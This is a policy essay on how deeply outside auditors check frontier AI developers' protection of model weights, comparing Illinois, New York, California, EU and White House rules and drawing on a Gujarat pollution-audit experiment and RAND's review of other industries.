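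A single level can also cover parts of an audit that were examined in very different depth. An auditor might spend two years on alignment with full access to the models, and three days on security reading policy documents. If she labels the whole report AAL-3, a customer worried about theft will greatly overestimate how thoroughly she checked security. Brundage and colleagues require every report to describe its scope and exclusions, but this helps only people who read that part. Giving each conclusion its own level would be safer, so that the same report could be AAL-3 on alignment and AAL-1 on the security of the weights.

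## Who sets the depth of an audit, and does it matter who pays?

An auditor can report that she worked at AAL-1 or AAL-3, but someone has to decide which level is thorough enough. Lawmakers can set the depth in a statute, the developer can choose it when hiring the auditor, or the auditor can decide as the work goes on. In 2026, most rules for frontier AI developers leave the choice to the developer and the auditor.

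### What the rules ask for

The table compares six sets of rules. A dash means that the rule sets nothing of that kind.

| Rule | Outside audit? | What the check covers | Who checks | From | Access and tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | Whether the developer met its legal duties and followed its own safety framework | A third party that the developer hires | 1 January 2028 | Access to necessary "materials"; no particular test |
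| New York's RAISE Act | No | The developer's risks and how it manages them | The developer | 1 January 2027 | – |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Voluntary certification | How the developer manages risk | Private bodies that the state designates | – | Each body proposes its own |
| California AB 1405, in its 2025 version | No, but it regulates auditors | – | Auditors registered with the state | 2027 | – |
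| EU Code of Practice, security chapter | Outside reviews are among the listed measures | Whether protections meet the developer's stated goal | The developer and outside reviewers | August 2025 | Lists simulated attacks, but allows equivalent measures |
| White House accord | Promised, but not legally required | Whether controls work as intended | An outside auditor or evaluator | Signed on 29 September 2026 | – |

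Most of these rules rely on developers' own accounts. The law firm Cooley explains in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) that recent laws in California, New York and the EU generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring independent verification. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, wrote at the time in *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) that the audit requirement had no counterpart in California or New York law.

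### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it keeps insiders and outsiders from altering or copying unreleased model weights. Once a year, an outside auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied".

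The audit can therefore be only as demanding as the framework. An auditor can check a specific commitment, such as having a second engineer approve every transfer of weights, but has much less to go on if the developer writes that it "follows industry practice on access". The act sets no security level, so a developer can pass by committing to modest measures and carrying them out.

The developer must give the auditor all the materials she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but may make her read them on its premises and forbid her to take notes or copies. The act doesn't mention server access or name any test, so one auditor might spend two weeks reading policies and approval logs, while another might insist on testing whether she can copy a harmless file without approval.

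The act gives the second auditor some support by requiring her to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to assess the developer's internal controls in detail. But accountants recognise both reasonable and limited assurance, and the Illinois General Assembly didn't specify which it wanted. The auditor's report must describe her methods and the information she reviewed, so a reader can probably find out how deep the audit went, unless the developer redacts that part to protect its cybersecurity.

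A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs about $1 million or more, and an AAL-1 audit well under $1 million. A developer that cared only about money would therefore choose the shallower AAL-1 audit, and might find a first penalty cheaper than an AAL-2 audit. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

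The act requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but the theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a criminal group copies the weights and sells them quietly, the developer may not have to report the theft under this rule. The yearly audit could then be the main way for an outsider to learn of the theft, and an auditor who only reads policies would probably miss it.

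### Certificates, letters and promises

The two California measures concern those who audit or certify developers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers. Certification was voluntary, but it gave developers a defence against some lawsuits. Each body would propose its own method for judging developers, so competing bodies could have offered checks of very different depth. AB 1405, in its 2025 version, required AI auditors to register with the state and gave the public a way to report misconduct, but it didn't require developers to hire an auditor.

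The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary too, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties in the AI Act. For the most capable models, these duties include adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duties are separate from Article 15, which covers high-risk systems. Under the code's security chapter, a developer states which attackers its protections should stop, including at least insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. The developer can replace a security measure listed in the code with another that achieves the same objective.

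The European Commission gained powers to enforce these duties in August 2026. Its first formal step that month was to send written requests for information about security practices. A written request is a form of document review in which the developer writes the answers. The Commission can fine a developer for incorrect or misleading information, which gives the request some force.

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act, or appoint independent experts to do so. It may do this if the developer's answers are insufficient, or to investigate serious risks at EU level. It can demand access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

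These powers are useful for checking how a model behaves. They are less useful for checking the claim about the criminal group, because Article 92 concerns access to the model and doesn't mention visits to offices or data centres. An expert with full access to the model could test it for months without learning who can copy its weights.

The White House accord is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promise four layers of control: safeguards on their models, an internal team that checks the safeguards, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

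Under the accord reported in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an outside assessor is to find out whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". That covers whether a control exists and works, but not whether it would defeat a particular attacker. The controls mainly concern what models can do and whether they might hack other systems, so a company could arguably keep its promise without having anyone examine how it guards its model weights.

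Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor and no single testing method. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, so they will have a large say in how deeply they are audited. The accord is also unlikely to replace the Illinois audit, because Illinois will accept compliance with a federal rule instead of its own only if that rule requires independent audits at least as strict, and the accord is voluntary.

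### An experiment in Gujarat

The Illinois act prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and decides whether to hire her again. Suppose she makes a profit of $300,000 on each audit and thinks a harsh report would cut her chance of another contract from 90% to 60%. If an honest report would be harsh, writing it would cost her an expected $90,000, even though this year's fee doesn't depend on what she finds.

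*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that measured how much damage it can do when firms choose and pay their own auditors. The experiment took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where many factories already had to hire an outside auditor of their choice every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator.

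The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories. They randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent technicians repeated a random fifth of the measurements, a step known as a back-check.
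- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust). Independent measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which is hard to explain by chance.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the old results can't be blamed simply on a few dishonest firms.

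The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest change compared with the usual differences between factories. Most of the cuts came from the dirtiest factories, whose owners could expect trouble from the regulator once it received accurate figures.

The experiment is unusually strong evidence because factories were randomly assigned to the new system. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so their separate effects are unknown. Paying auditors centrally, for example, might achieve little if nobody repeats the measurements.

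### What would carry over to AI developers

The same conflict of interest arises in audits of AI developers. An AI developer is a large client with few competitors, so an auditor who loses one may not easily find another. An unpaid evaluator has a similar problem if she depends on the developer for access, because the developer can decline to invite her back.

Back-checks would work for the parts of an audit that a second person can repeat. Suppose an auditor reports that the approval step is on for all 40 servers that hold weights, when it is off for four. A second assessor who inspects eight servers at random has about a 61% chance of finding at least one of the four. An auditor who knew this in advance would be less tempted to sign off on servers she had not inspected.

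Judgements are harder to check this way than chimney measurements, where two technicians should get similar numbers. Two experts who assess whether a criminal gang could reach the weights may honestly disagree, so a different answer from the second doesn't show that the first was careless. Using a second assessor also means that one more outsider knows the developer's secrets.

Random assignment works well only when there are many suitable auditors. Only a few organisations can currently assess a frontier developer, and they have different skills, so a lottery might send biologists to inspect a computing cluster. It might also pick a firm that already advises a competitor. A regulator could still keep a short list of qualified firms for each subject, remove those with conflicts of interest, and choose one of the rest at random.

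Central payment would be easier. The Illinois act already requires large developers to pay fees to cover its administrative costs, so the state could collect money for audits in much the same way. The legislature would have to amend the act first, because each developer currently hires its own auditor.

The Gujarat system corrected auditors who had a reason to misreport. It would help much less when everyone is honestly mistaken, as several AI developers were about their test environments, because an auditor with no financial interest in the result can make the same mistake.

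The Gujarat regulator could also act on what it learned. If an AI auditor reports that a storage cluster is badly protected, someone has to be able to make the developer fix it. Under the accord, the developer's own board committee has that job.

### Lessons from other American industries

The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines how the United States enforces security in other fields. It refers to seven systems of rules but lists eight, which cover chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, classified contracts, defence contractors, government cloud services, medical records and card payments.

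Self-assessment alone worked poorly. In the early years of HIPAA, the federal law that protects medical records, the health department relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample of them, it found that violations were widespread and many organisations lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department had the same experience with its contractors.

An audit requirement also needs people to enforce it. HIPAA covers more than a million organisations, but the number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while complaints and breaches rose. FedRAMP took so long to approve new cloud services that some agencies used unapproved ones. Far fewer companies develop frontier AI, so a small team could inspect all of them if it could recruit people with the right skills.

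Even compulsory tests can be shallow. The payment card industry requires outside scans of companies' networks, but some approved scanning tools failed to detect known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates. A law that required only a "vulnerability scan" of an AI developer could have the same result.

When the electricity industry's standards were voluntary, some members didn't fully follow them, and the industry's own body had no power to compel them. Congress gave it enforcement powers in 2005. Legal authority can also lapse, as the government's authority over security at chemical plants did in 2023. An independent review had already found that the government's cybersecurity guidance for those plants had gone more than ten years without an update.

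Mitch and colleagues set out four options for AI, from voluntary cooperation to government-enforced standards. Only the last would require developers to accept in-person inspections and penetration tests by government teams, though voluntary cooperation could also give willing developers more access to government penetration testing. They expect enforced standards to give the best security, including some defence against hostile states, at the highest cost to developers. This is their judgement, as too little public data exists on how secure the regulated companies were for them to establish which approach works best.

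### Fixed tests or the auditor's judgement?

There is a reasonable case for letting the people involved in an audit decide its depth. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, makes part of that case in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and wants developers to choose when they happen and how deep they go. A review of the developer's own work may be enough for a model with limited abilities, while a model close to a dangerous threshold may also need independent testing. The forum adds that few organisations can do this work well and that no technical standards exist yet.

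The Frontier Model Forum is discussing what models can do and how well their safeguards work. Its reasons are weaker for the theft of model weights, where testing is better established. Its members would also undergo the assessments, so they have an interest in choosing the terms. Still, the forum concedes that a review of test methods can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the tests.

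Fixed rules can also make security worse. One expert told the RAND researchers that companies may treat a detailed standard as a list of boxes to tick and assume they are secure once they finish it. Rules can also fit a site badly. RAND gives the example of a requirement to fence off any site with dangerous chemicals. On an open university campus, locks and access checks at the laboratory would work better. An auditor who can use her judgement would see this. If an engineer mentions an old backup server, she can also spend the afternoon on it instead of moving to the next item on her list.

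Against this, Avani Desai argues that vague rules make audits impossible to compare. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), she writes that the White House accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would gain business if the rules required them. But anyone can check the accord's wording, which does leave all three points open.

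Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, published methods and independent reviews of their work. Accreditation can show that an assessor is competent and has procedures for staying impartial, but an accredited assessor still wants to keep her clients. Under the Common Criteria, vendors could shop for lenient laboratories even though governments licensed all the laboratories.

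Lawmakers can also define a compulsory audit so narrowly that it achieves little. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have done little to change how employers behave. The centre warns that badly designed assessment systems may overlook the most serious risks or protect companies more than the public. An AI developer could benefit in this way if an Illinois audit found that it fully complied with a weak framework, because customers might take the result as proof of good security.

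The British government of the time focused on improving the assessors, and planned to start with a code of ethics and a skills framework for the profession. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024, and estimated that the market could grow to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI fell. Independent assessors made up a fairly small part of it. Better assessors would make it safer to leave the depth of an audit to their discretion, but a growing market could also give developers more assessors to shop among.

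Who pays matters most when the auditor has a lot of discretion. An auditor who only has to give her opinion on whether security is adequate can favor her client in many small ways that no back-check would reveal. She has little room to be lenient if the law requires her to try to copy a harmless file off every server that holds weights, and a second assessor can repeat that test.

Audits of weight security would probably work better with a compulsory minimum and room for the auditor's judgement above it. The minimum could include an inspection of randomly chosen servers, attempts to get around the approval step, and a simulated theft by a team with a stated budget. An auditor could replace a test that didn't fit if she showed that the substitute tested the same thing, much as the payment card industry's rules allow substitutes for security measures. She would also have perhaps a third of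 her time to investigate whatever worried her most, and the developer wouldn't know in advance where she planned to look.

Somebody other than the developer would have to set that minimum and update it as attacks change. A regulator might set it too low or leave it untouched for a decade, as happened with chemical plants. But a published minimum would let outsiders see what every auditor had to do and argue that it should be stricter. Outsiders can't do either when each developer negotiates the depth of its audit in private.
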